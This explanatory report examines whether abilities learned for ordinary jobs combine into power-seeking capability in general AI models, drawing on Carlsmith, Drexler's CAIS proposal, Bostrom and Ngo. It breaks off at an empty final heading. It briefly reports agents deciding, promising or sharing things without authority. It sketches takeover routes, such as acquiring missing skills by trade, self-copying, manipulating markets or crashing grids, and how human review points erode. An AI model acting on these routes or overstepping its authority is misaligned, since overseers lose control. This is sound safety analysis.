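# Whether separately useful abilities combine into power-seeking capability within one general AI model

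## The argument and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, power-seeking capability means an AI system's ability to gain and keep resources, access or influence that others did not intend to give it. Seeking power in this way would draw on several abilities, such as persuasion, hacking, running servers, handling money and long-range planning, each of which is useful in some ordinary job. Developers now train single AI models to do many ordinary jobs. Researchers disagree about whether such training also gives a model power-seeking capability, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when a model has to combine separately learned abilities in one task.

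Suppose a developer trains one model on the work of six people at a company: their code, recruiting emails, ledgers, server logs, client calls and slide decks.

| Job | What the work teaches | Use in an effort to gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer | Reading unfamiliar code, finding its flaws, getting changes accepted | Breaking into other systems |
| Recruiter | Finding people, guessing what would move them, talking them into taking on work | Getting humans to act on its behalf |
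| Bookkeeper | Paying, invoicing, opening accounts, knowing what an auditor checks | Getting money and moving it quietly |
| Cloud administrator | Renting servers, managing keys and passwords, copying software to new machines | A place to run, and spare copies |
| Account manager | Keeping a client's trust for months, bargaining, learning who decides | Influence over people with authority |
| Strategy analyst | Modelling rivals and markets, putting steps in order over a year or more | A plan, and a view of which gains are worth having |

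The right-hand column overlaps heavily with the list in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) of means an AI system might use to gain power. That list includes hacking, computing power, money, human labour, social influence and secrecy. Knowing what auditors check and what server logs record would help with secrecy. The six jobs omit some of Carlsmith's entries, such as automated factories, new technology and the capacity for large-scale destruction, but they cover most of what a more modest attempt to gain power would need.

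The skills used in any single job are not nearly enough. A cloud administrator's skills can keep a copy of a program running, but only until the bill is due. Paying the bill requires an account, opening the account often requires an identity check, and passing the check may require a human who has agreed to help. Each step depends on the result of the one before it. In this report, composition means doing a task like this, which requires two or more abilities that depend on one another's results.

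### One network, many jobs

A general model is a single neural network that can do many kinds of work. The network has a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs. Developers don't reserve any part of the weights for bookkeeping, and what the network learns from ledgers is stored in the same set of weights as what it learns from server logs. In this report, abilities stored in the same set of weights are "held together".

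A language model by itself turns text into more text. Developers make it into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it turn after turn. An episode is one continuous run on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. During an episode, the model usually writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer or an action. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so it loses what it learned when the episode ends unless the scaffold saves it. Abilities are "used together" when the model uses them in the same episode for the same goal.

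One reason to put all six jobs in one network is that the first stage of training already uses an enormous, mixed body of text that touches on all of them. Carlsmith adds that most useful tasks may have little training data of their own, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to build a model with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each task.

Later training can temporarily split abilities across separate models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, needs a reward suited to the domain. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this usually produces a family of specialists from one base model, with one for competition mathematics, another for programming and a third for following instructions. A specialist here is a system built for one kind of work and poor at the rest. Developers often merge these models before release. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next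 Technical Report* (2026) explains that merging lets a single model handle varied tasks without an extra system to route each request to the right expert.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese general model, gives the method in detail. The developers train each specialist separately, then use more than ten of them as teachers for one student. The student writes its own answers, and at every word a teacher's probabilities for the next word serve as the standard. Training reduces this quantity:

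L = w₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher₁) + w₂ · KL(student ‖ teacher₂) + …

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Each w is the weight given to that teacher. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar pipeline with seven teachers.

The formula has one term per teacher. The DeepSeek developers intend the student to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code, and no term requires tasks that need both. A teacher's domain may already mix abilities, as software engineering does. Still, this stage of training is meant to keep the separate abilities in one model, and any skill at combining them across domains has to come from somewhere else.

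Evaluators now assume that such models have broad abilities. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 44 occupations, on tasks built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *CoworkerBench* (2026) places agents in 60 occupations inside simulated organisations, with mail, chat, a calendar and 482 simulated colleagues across its 100 tasks. The agents mostly complete the work, but they often decide, promise or share things without the authority to do so.

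### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith picks out three properties that would make a system's power-seeking worth taking seriously.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
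- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models behind those plans are broad and accurate enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment would lead to.

Existing systems can have some of these properties without others. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the board. When a language model writes an excellent business plan on request, that does not count as planning, because the model did not produce the text to advance an objective of its own. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system can work out, about as well as a person could, what would follow if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off.

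In the six-jobs example, the first five jobs offer possible examples of advanced capability, and the strategy analyst's work calls most directly for the other two properties. Carlsmith expects demand for both, since making and selling products or running experiments means choosing actions by their likely results in unfamiliar conditions. But he is wary of this inference, because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little understanding of the wider situation. A company might likewise get adequate strategy papers from a model that lacks strategic awareness.

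A model could have all three properties and never use them to seek power, because being able to seek power is different from being inclined to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats capability and propensity as separate conditions for losing control of an AI system, along with a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

### The argument in five steps

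1. For each component ability there is an ordinary job that needs it.
2. Developers train one model on all of those jobs.
3. The weights of that model therefore hold all the abilities together.
4. A model that holds abilities together can use them together.
5. Building specialists, or spreading the abilities over several systems, would not stop this.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the labour market and the habits of AI developers, and they are fairly safe to accept, apart from Carlsmith's doubt about planning. The conclusion depends mostly on the later steps.

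Step 3 would be false if learning one job overwrote another, or if companies shipped a separate network for each job. It would also be false for any model from which developers had deliberately left out one ingredient. Training reports and tests across many occupations help assess the first two possibilities, and proposals to build systems with a missing ingredient are relevant to the third. The evidence so far favours step 3. The DeepSeek developers report that their way of merging specialists largely avoids the performance loss that other methods, such as combining the weights directly, often cause. Step 3 requires only that the merged model has every ability to a useful degree, even if some are stronger than others.

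Step 4 concerns whether a model that has several abilities can use them together. Many people speak two languages well but cannot interpret between them. Similarly, the step would be false if a model did each part of a task reliably but failed when it had to use the result of one part in the next.

Measuring this takes care because long tasks are harder than short ones. If a model completes each of ten links 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will complete the whole chain about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A score near 35% would show an accumulation of ordinary errors and no special difficulty in combining the links. A score of 5% would be evidence against step 4. A score well above 35% would suggest that the model notices and repairs its mistakes along the way.

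It also matters whether the model is allowed to write out intermediate results. With a chain of thought, it can write down the first result and then use it, which turns one hard composition into two easier tasks. An experiment that forbids this tests a stricter version of step 4 than most working agents have to meet. The most controlled tests teach a model two facts or skills separately and then ask for something that needs both. Trials of whole network attacks are less controlled but closer to real conditions.

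Much of the literature studies abilities one at a time and so does not address how they combine. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties, including persuasion, strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system making working copies of itself). They list as a limitation that they did not model how the properties contribute jointly. Bengio and colleagues do consider the combination. They write that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world environments, and they judged this to be beyond current systems. But they made that judgement in February 2026, when by their account the best models succeeded only half the time on software tasks of a little over two hours. By July, one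 incident had already involved coding, impersonation and persuasion in a single run.

Step 5 is an objection to the obvious remedy of keeping the abilities apart, and it does not follow from the other four steps. It would be false if dividing the abilities removed something that coordination could not restore, such as speed, secrecy or a plan for the whole effort. The test cases involve specialists and systems made of parts, from Carlsmith's imagined specialist researcher and imagined company run by modules to real collections of agents. If step 5 is true, it can support the worry without step 4, because it hardly matters whether one model could do everything alone when several systems can combine their abilities well enough.

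### Four ways of keeping abilities apart

"Separate" can mean at least four things, and a proposal that secures one of them may leave the others untouched.

Separate weights are the most literal version, with one network learning bookkeeping and another learning server administration. This separation may not last. The DeepSeek pipeline produces separate specialists as an intermediate step toward a general model, and merging is getting easier. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* fuses specialists without the usual further training, by collecting statistics as each one processes its own answers and then solving one linear equation per layer. Anyone relying on separate weights needs some assurance that nobody will merge them later.

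With separate episodes, the same model does bookkeeping in one run and administers servers in another, and neither run has access to what the other found. The weights still hold both abilities, so a single instruction that called for both would end this separation. A shared memory file, or a message left where the next run will read it, would also end it. Scaffolds often provide such memory on purpose, because an assistant that forgets everything between tasks is less useful.

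Companies already use permissions to divide work among people. A bookkeeper may know how to run a server but have no password for one. *WorkWorlds* (2026), an evaluation built on a reconstructed pharmaceutical company, reproduces this with employee seats that determine what each holder can see and change. Bengio and colleagues distinguish permissions, the actions a system has authority to take, from access, the channels through which it can affect anything. A customer-service chatbot without access to cloud servers has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent with that access.

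How well permissions work depends on what enforces them. Lacking a password can stop even a very capable model, at least until it finds a flaw in the software or a colleague who will share the password. A rule about what the agent may promise or disclose works only if the agent follows it, and the *CoworkerBench* results suggest that agents often don't.

Finally, agents with separate owners can have identical weights. Two firms may rent the same model, one for recruiting and the other for bookkeeping. Neither firm can give orders to the other's agent, and each firm has its own passwords, budget and legal duties. An effort that needed both agents would have to combine their work across the two firms through trade, deception or secret cooperation. Trade is the easiest, since an agent with money can buy bookkeeping as any small business does, and the seller doesn't need to know what the accounts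 are for.

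## Carlsmith's specialised researcher and his company run by modules

In his report, Carlsmith imagines two systems that bear on whether keeping abilities apart would work. The first, which he offers as a way to make AI safer, is a research AI that excels at one kind of science but lacks the other skills that bring power. The second is a company whose chief executive's work is done by a group of separate AI modules. This complicates the first idea, because the company plans and pursues a goal although none of its modules does.

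### A researcher that can't hack or persuade

Most work on preventing AI systems from seeking power focuses on controlling their objectives. Carlsmith points out that developers can also limit a system's capabilities. People can predict and correct a less capable system more easily. Such a system would also struggle to gain and keep power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they allow it.

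Specialisation is one way to limit a system's capabilities. Carlsmith imagines a system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy. He thinks it "seems much less dangerous" than a system with all those skills, and about as useful for curing cancer.

The claim about usefulness is plausible. A cancer institute wants good hypotheses and good experiments from its research system, and people or other AI systems can pay the invoices and run the servers. As Carlsmith notes, automating a wide variety of tasks doesn't require one system that can do all of them.

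The claim about safety needs more care, because Carlsmith assumes that the researcher still plans and has strategic awareness. It could work out that more computing power would speed up its research, or that the research would stop if someone switched it off. But it lacks a good way of acting on these conclusions, such as talking an administrator into granting access or breaking into another institute's machines. Carlsmith also mentions a variant with broad skills that plans strategically only on a narrow set of inputs. That variant has all the abilities, and its safety depends on the planning staying off for all other inputs.

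Specialists have commercial advantages too. The camera and flashlight in a phone are worse than the best separate ones, human organisations divide labour, and developers can shape an AI system for one task far more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person. If these were the only considerations, the market might produce safe specialists on its own.

### Why developers might build the generalist anyway

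Carlsmith sets four benefits of generality against this.

- Employers prize some people for their broad skills, including chief executives, generals and personal assistants. He treats this as suggestive only. Farmers have broad skills as well, and automated agriculture doesn't need a robot farmer.
- A general system can adapt when the work changes. A factory full of specialised robots may need new ones each time it redesigns a product.
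- Several specialists can cost more to create and store than one general system. People carry a phone instead of a separate flashlight, camera and microphone.
- Where a task needs several abilities, one system is easier to coordinate than many. A single assistant is more convenient than one for email, another for scheduling and a third for travel.

The first three are mostly about cost and convenience, and they could change with the technology. The fourth directly concerns how abilities combine. An assistant booking a flight needs to know if someone has just emailed to move the meeting. Separate systems must pass that information along, and they can lose or garble it. An attempt to gain power through separate systems would face the same problem, so poor coordination between specialists offers some protection.

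This protection is fragile, though, because businesses have strong reasons to improve coordination for ordinary work. Carlsmith adds that a well-coordinated set of specialists "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system".

The shortage of training data for many jobs also favours general systems. Carlsmith's examples are designing a good railway system and being an effective chief executive, which a developer can't easily train a specialist to do from scratch. He allows that general agents might later become quite specialised. But such an agent may still be passable at many other things, as a surgeon can usually write a persuasive letter, so its safety depends partly on how weak its other abilities are.

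### The danger of a single ability

Carlsmith warns that even a specialist can be very dangerous. A system highly skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. One skilled in science could design a new virus, one with control over automated weapons could use them, and one skilled at social manipulation could swing an election. This is partly why his definition of advanced capability requires only superiority at some set of tasks that bring power, and doesn't strictly require generality.

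The science example is a problem for Carlsmith's proposal, since science is the one thing the cancer researcher is good at. But the four examples don't all show power-seeking capability. A virus can do terrible damage without giving its designer any lasting resources or influence. To turn the damage into power, the designer would have to make threats, bargain and survive the response. Winning an election for someone gives the system lasting influence only if the winner remains dependent on it or loyal to it.

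Self-copying comes closest to being enough for lasting power on its own, because people have to find and remove every copy. But the copies need somewhere to run, and when Carlsmith describes such a case to a reviewer, the escaped system also makes money and improves its own capabilities, which takes more than hacking. His warning about specialists is therefore strongest when it concerns harm. For lasting power, most of them would need other abilities, whether their own or someone else's.

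### A chief executive in four parts

The second example concerns a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. Carlsmith credits the idea to Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed his report. The company uses four modules:

1. An earnings predictor estimates how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. A generator produces plans that the predictor expects to lead to high earnings.
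3. A judgement predictor estimates whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
4. A task divider breaks the plan into smaller jobs and assigns them to further systems.

Carlsmith doesn't specify how the modules connect, but a simple rule would be enough:

choose the plan p with the highest E(p), among plans where J(p) ≥ t

Here E is the predicted gain in earnings, J is the predicted chance that the judges would approve, and t is the lowest chance the company accepts. Suppose the company sells booking software to hospitals, t is 90%, and the generator has produced three plans. The figures are invented.

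| Plan | E: predicted gain | J: predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices by a tenth | $2 million | 99% |
| Buy the data service that every rival depends on | $9 million | 93% |
| Bribe a hospital official to cancel a rival's contract | $15 million | 2% |

The rule rejects the bribe and selects the purchase. The task divider then assigns one system to estimate what the data service is worth, another to draft an offer and a third to arrange the money. If the purchase succeeds, the company gains power over its rivals. If the owners only wanted better software and steady sales, they did not intend to grant this power.

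None of the modules meets Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner on its own. The earnings predictor has a model of the world, but it only answers questions. The generator comes closest, since it looks for plans that score well, but it doesn't act on them, and Carlsmith distinguishes generating a plan from agentic planning. The task divider acts on a plan it didn't choose. Once connected, the modules do meet the definition, because together they have an objective (earnings), a model of the world, a way to choose between plans and a way to carry them out.

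Strategic awareness arises in a similar way. To estimate that the purchase would earn $9 million, the earnings predictor has to represent the effects of controlling the rivals' supplier. Carlsmith reserves the term "strategic awareness" for models that a planner uses to make its plans, so the predictor on its own doesn't have it, but the company as a whole does because the predictor's estimates determine which plan goes ahead.

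Without the generator, the company would have no plans to choose from, and without the earnings predictor, it would have no reason to choose one plan over another. Without the task divider, it would have a written plan but no tasks to carry out. The judgement predictor, which is the safeguard, is the only module the company could remove and still plan well, but it would then pay the bribe.

The company's engineers set out to automate an executive, so Carlsmith says the system's planning is not "emergent" in the sense of accidental or unanticipated. He separately raises the possibility that modules could interact to produce agent-like behaviour nobody designed. The chief executive example supports the narrower claim that a system can plan strategically although its parts don't, and isn't evidence for undesigned behaviour. Cicero, a real system that joins a separately trained negotiator and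 planner, is only a partial parallel, because one of its modules does plan.

### Where one system ends

Carlsmith's definitions allow for a company run by modules. He writes that a system with advanced capabilities "can consist of many smaller systems interacting". When he defines agentic planning, he says he is not assuming that "agentic planners cannot be constituted by many interacting, non-agentic-planning systems".

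Under Carlsmith's definitions, integration depends on whether the result of one ability reaches the next, and whether something uses the combined results to choose and carry out actions for a goal. The definitions apply equally whether the four modules sit in one set of weights or in four data centres, as long as the same information flows between them and they produce the same plan.

This also counts against the worry about general models, because two abilities in one network aren't integrated in this sense unless the model can use a result from one in the other.

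The example shows little more than that the fifth step of the argument, that dividing abilities among systems wouldn't help, could be true. Carlsmith stipulates that the modules do their jobs and understand one another's outputs. Real modules might misinterpret those outputs often enough to make the company useless, and a thought experiment can't show how often they would.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel observes that groups, rather than individuals, carry out most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. Developing the International Space Station, for example, took thousands of people with different skills, along with many pieces of software. One large neural network might do such work in future, but Garfinkel would bet on a significant degree of modularity.

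He also thinks the difference between unified and modular systems could be extremely important. If the danger comes from how a company connects its models, research on how to train each model may miss it. In that case, the design of institutions would be a better guide than human psychology, and the difficulty of understanding large organisations might matter more than that of understanding neural networks. Carlsmith agrees with much of this, but says people "could just end up with both difficulties".

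Carlsmith also replies that if engineers can't write basic cognitive abilities by hand and must train networks to have them, they will probably find it hard to assemble complicated combinations by hand too. This counts against his own example, because much of the useful thinking would then happen inside the modules. A generator good enough to replace a chief executive's imagination might have to weigh consequences and order steps internally, which would make it look like a planner itself. Carlsmith suggests that developers might limit the work inside each module, for instance by giving it only short-term objectives. The larger the modules are, the closer his example comes to an ordinary case of one capable model with some helpers.

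### The objection that every firm is an agent

If an agent can consist of parts that aren't agents, then ordinary firms seem to count as agents too. They have objectives, choose plans by their expected results, and understand what market power would bring them. The argument's terms may be too broad if they put every software company in the same class as a dangerous AI.

Part of this is correct. The philosopher Christian List (2021) describes corporations, courts and states as organised collectives that can act as goal-directed agents in their own right, often with considerable power. Carlsmith also accepts that groups can be agent-like. In his report, he counts those made up centrally of people as "human", and adds that this needn't mean they are harmless.

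Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, finds the comparison reassuring because laws and competition more or less keep Amazon in check, even though it has a great deal of power and its objectives don't match humanity's very well. Aschenbrenner expects the same of AI systems, which would arrive in a world with many other AI systems, including many narrow ones for jobs such as cyber defence.

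Carlsmith answers that agents can keep one another in check without protecting anybody else. No single human rules the world, and human institutions restrain each other, but chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans as a whole. He imagines several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and each strong enough to hold off the others. People would still lose out if they could no longer compete with any of them. This reply depends on AI systems becoming far more capable than people and the tools people control. Where that hasn't happened, Aschenbrenner's comparison with Amazon is good.

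A fully automated company would also differ from Amazon in having no human employees. Human organisations can do far more than individuals, particularly when they can split the work, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways. An accountant may refuse to sign the accounts, and employees get tired, leave, or talk to journalists. Carlsmith notes that a company without people would lack such constraints.

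Carlsmith says that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who treated it as a very big human would often predict its behaviour wrongly. The same caution applies to his modular executive. Its selection rule explains why it buys the data service, but not how the company will behave when two modules disagree or when its predictions turn out badly.

### Points where people can refuse

A modular system has a practical advantage over a unified one because it has points where people can stop it. In the hospital software company, the generator has to pass its plan to the task divider, so a person could read the plan first and reject it. Another person could approve each payment, and a real panel could replace the module that predicts what a panel would decide.

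Carlsmith agrees that human checks of this kind may be valuable and could reduce the role of fully automated planners in the economy. Garfinkel also thinks keeping people involved is much more promising if problems arise mainly from interactions between systems than if individual systems sought power, and he is more optimistic about a world with the first kind of problem. Carlsmith agrees with him about this too.

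Carlsmith worries that the checks won't last. As AI systems become faster and more sophisticated, people will hold them back more and more, and companies will feel pressure to remove those people from the process. In a hypothetical case where human staff need 90 days to prepare a plan and a panel needs two days to review it, the review takes about 2% of the total time. If modules prepare the plan in ten minutes and the panel still needs two days, the review takes more than 99% of the time, so only cutting the review would save much time.

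Carlsmith's example already takes this step, since its third module predicts how human judges would rule, so no human judge has to look at the plan. This is quick and cheap, and it may be accurate on familiar cases. But the generator produces many plans, and the rule picks the most profitable of those that pass. If the predictor wrongly approves a few very profitable plans, the company will tend to choose them. A panel of human judges also makes mistakes, but it can ask questions and notice that something is odd.

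Carlsmith notes that keeping a person in a role, rather than giving it to an AI, may make no difference if the work doesn't meaningfully constrain the overall system. For example, a reviewer who approves 400 plans a day probably doesn't meaningfully constrain it.

The prediction about pressure is plausible, but it concerns what companies will choose, and Eric Drexler, who has proposed building AI as many specialised services, disputes it. Modularity lets humans refuse, but rules or liability are needed to preserve that ability. Companies already put up with slow auditors because the law requires them, and a law could require a human signature on large purchases by automated firms. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that may slow or stop the adoption of autonomous agents, though Branwen expects the pressure never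 to go away.

### Using one ability to get the others

The cancer researcher may not be safe, even though nobody has connected it to a negotiator or a hacker. In chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a system with one very strong ability might use it to acquire the ones it lacks.

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, lists the six abilities Bostrom considers: improving AI systems, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He calls an ability a "superpower" only when a system is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. That is a much higher standard than Carlsmith's, which requires a system to outperform the best humans.

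The clearest route is through AI research, because a system that is excellent at designing AI but very bad with people could build itself the social skills it lacks. Bostrom thinks strategic planning could also work, for example if a system arranged to become the project that human programmers most wanted to improve. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* adds less direct routes. A system that is extremely skilled at persuasion could recruit human AI researchers to help. A system could also raise money through hacking or economic work, and with plenty of money it might need only ordinary social skills to hire people with the abilities it lacked.

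In these last cases the specialist buys or borrows someone else's skill instead of learning it, and so builds something like Carlsmith's modular company around itself. Carlsmith thinks it is easier to control which new capabilities a system develops if its weights stay fixed after training. Fixed weights would stop the cancer researcher from teaching itself to hack, but they wouldn't stop it from paying a hacker.

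The reading group's discussion of a stock-trading AI shows that what a system can do depends heavily on what it is connected to. One participant feared that such a system could gather a significant share of the world's wealth, giving its owners power they could use in other areas. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper, rather than allow that. A third pointed out that a system able only to buy and sell could still disrupt the economy by accumulating assets. However, it would have trouble doing anything else with them. It couldn't hire a lawyer, for example, because its only outputs would be buy and sell orders.

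Bostrom's examples tend to assume that a specialised system has some ordinary competence outside its speciality. In a takeover story he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, only the molecular design requires superhuman ability. The system also has to order materials and find a person who will follow simple instructions. Bostrom rightly says these steps need no more than human intelligence, but a specialist in this report's sense is poor at everything outside its field and might fail at them.

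Such a narrow specialist may also be hard to build. Bostrom suggests that an engineering AI might need a wide range of abilities to interpret its users' requests, predict how a design would behave in the real world, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. The same could hold for cancer research. Carlsmith's specialist is most plausible when its job is small, such as only proposing molecules. A system that runs a whole research programme has to deal with suppliers, hospitals and regulators, and each of those tasks teaches it something about influencing people.

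A specialist could plausibly acquire the abilities it lacks if it recognises what they are, produces something it can trade for them or use to build them, and has a way to trade. It also needs passable skill at the steps in between and enough of a lead that others don't stop it. An AI research system with its own servers and permission to train new models meets most of these conditions. A cancer research system that answers questions about molecules, holds no money and communicates only with scientists who check its work meets very few.

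Bostrom's takeover scenario supposes a superintelligent system with no peers, which makes it easy to overlook that a system needs a lead over others. Against capable defenders, skill in one field may not bring much power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, objects more generally that a large gain in intelligence needn't bring an equally large gain in power. Carlsmith concedes to Aschenbrenner that narrow cyber-defence systems would help greatly if they could stop power-seeking AI systems from hacking, but adds that there are other ways to get power, including persuasion, coercion and trade. Trade may be the hardest to block, because a system that could offer nothing of value to anyone would not be worth building.

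## Drexler's proposal for many specialised services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to challenge the picture, common in AI safety, of a single agent that improves itself until it far outstrips everyone else. He argues that AI can reach the same level of ability as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task. He calls this collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and expects the specialised systems to trade with one another routinely. The services would include hacking and military strategy, but no single system would need every ability, and none would need an open-ended aim.

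### What counts as a service

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, specifies in his summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then finished. A system that could translate any book well would need a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history and human motives. Drexler sees no danger in that knowledge by itself, because the system applies it only to the text it is given. So even in 2019 he defined a narrow service by its task, and the knowledge behind it could be very broad.

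He also distinguishes competence from learning. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, people would still recognise the expert's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, freeze it, test it and release it, while they develop the next version separately.

### Why Drexler expected many systems

Drexler based his forecast on how AI researchers worked at the time. They picked a problem, chose an objective and trained a system for it. A product that needed both vision and planning got a separate component for each. Drexler expected AI to take over more and more of this research through many tools, each speeding up one part of it. Progress could then become very fast without any agent that rewrites itself.

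Drexler also thinks knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but a chemist can learn chemistry without learning to handle customers. Someone has to coordinate the four, and that job overlaps only a little with any of them. He concludes that no service will require every ability, and that merging the day-to-day work of these fields would bring little benefit.

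Training one system to do everything also looked very hard. Researchers were struggling to transfer what a network had learned in one video game even to a similar game. Drexler asks what inputs and what objective could train one network to be good at conversation, driving and AI research, and writes that "generality is a challenge, not a default". Intensive training on one task should also remove whatever doesn't help with it, including any planning beyond the task.

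The writer Scott Alexander compares specialised AI services with physical technology in his 2019 review of Drexler's report. Evolution had to put running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. By this analogy, a superintelligent service for running presidential campaigns could not design a rocket.

Some of Drexler's evidence gives only weak support for separate services. He describes a Google translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of the network's thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects, and the design raised the network's capacity more than a thousandfold with little extra computation. Drexler takes this to suggest that division of labour helps even within a task that seems indivisible. He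 may be right, but Google trained the experts together as parts of one network. This kind of division reduces the computation needed to run a model but leaves all its abilities in the same set of weights.

### How a collection could cover every task

A collection of specialists seems bound to have gaps. Drexler's answer is to picture all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. He suggests that software could use such a map directly. It would turn each request into a list of numbers, q, and compare it with a list kᵢ that describes each service:

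similarity = (q · kᵢ) / (|q| |kᵢ|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software sends the request to the service with the highest score. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The best match might be a service that predicts which airline passengers won't turn up, and a little retraining would adapt it. Such lookups were already practical at large scale in 2019. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

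If no existing service matches a request, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. This takes longer and uses more resources the first time, but the new service can then handle similar requests. Because the collection includes this ability to build services, Drexler holds that it is as general as any single agent could be. He therefore sees little practical reason to build such an agent.

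Drexler includes services that coordinate other services, so the collection can combine abilities as well as find the right service for one task. A client who wanted to rent servers under a false name, break into a competitor's network and sell what they found there could in principle order each part and have a coordinating service combine them. Drexler accepts that services could empower people who mean harm. So the collection as a whole has power-seeking capability, and his claim that it is safe depends on no single service having all of the abilities or a reason to assemble them.

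### Limited tasks and large projects

Drexler argues that the services have no reason to seek power because each task is limited. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would lead a system to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. But a program that has thirty seconds and one computer to choose a move gains nothing from planning to acquire more computers.

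Drexler thinks the people running large, long projects can divide them into limited jobs. One service consults the client, while others propose designs, supply resources, check quality or install upgrades. Each has a budget and a deadline, so the project may last twenty years without any system in it planning beyond the next week.

In Carlsmith's example of a company run by modules, the company pursues a long-term goal although none of its modules does. This is a difficulty for Drexler's proposal, and he partly accepts it. He writes that an economy of services would tend to accumulate resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does, but that calling this a "will" would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. He also says that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and that connected services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

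People could also create such an agent on purpose. Drexler imagines a system with full access to the internet and other AI services, whose only objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices, then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. This plan requires finance, persuasion and hacking, and the system could use other services for any of these abilities it lacks. A single open-ended objective is enough to remove the protection that came from dividing abilities among services.

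### Ngo on dividing the work

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, talked with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019). He agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

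Ngo argues that some tasks don't divide well, such as writing his reply to Drexler. He had to keep in mind, and keep revising, an overall impression of Drexler's ideas drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge. He can't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He doesn't object to modules as such, but CAIS needs modules whose jobs people can specify, and he expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to do better. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

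Ngo also points out that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. A recruiter and an account manager both have to read a message and work out what its writer wants. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system. It is more efficient still if that system can learn a new job quickly, as a person does, without being retrained.

Alexander makes a similar point about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which presumably comes from knowing about thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work may need systems that have a broad model of the world, reason across fields and learn as they go, but maintains that these systems could still be services. That may be true by definition, but "service" then describes what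 someone uses a system for and no longer limits what the system can do. Ngo makes the same complaint when he calls the notion fuzzy.

Ngo's most relevant objection here concerns the system that coordinates the others. It needs a broad understanding of the world to combine modules for an unfamiliar task, and it would need to run for a long time to follow complicated plans through to the end. If it has a goal, it can use the modules to pursue that goal. It wouldn't need to know how to hack if it knew when a break-in would help and which service to ask.

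Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the overseer into limited services, which again raises the question of how competitive divided systems can be. They agree more about the danger of removing people. Drexler told Ngo that he too would worry about AI systems merging into one that runs a company with a goal like maximising shareholder value, and that he considers this more relevant than other threats.

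### Shah and Dai on building the agent anyway

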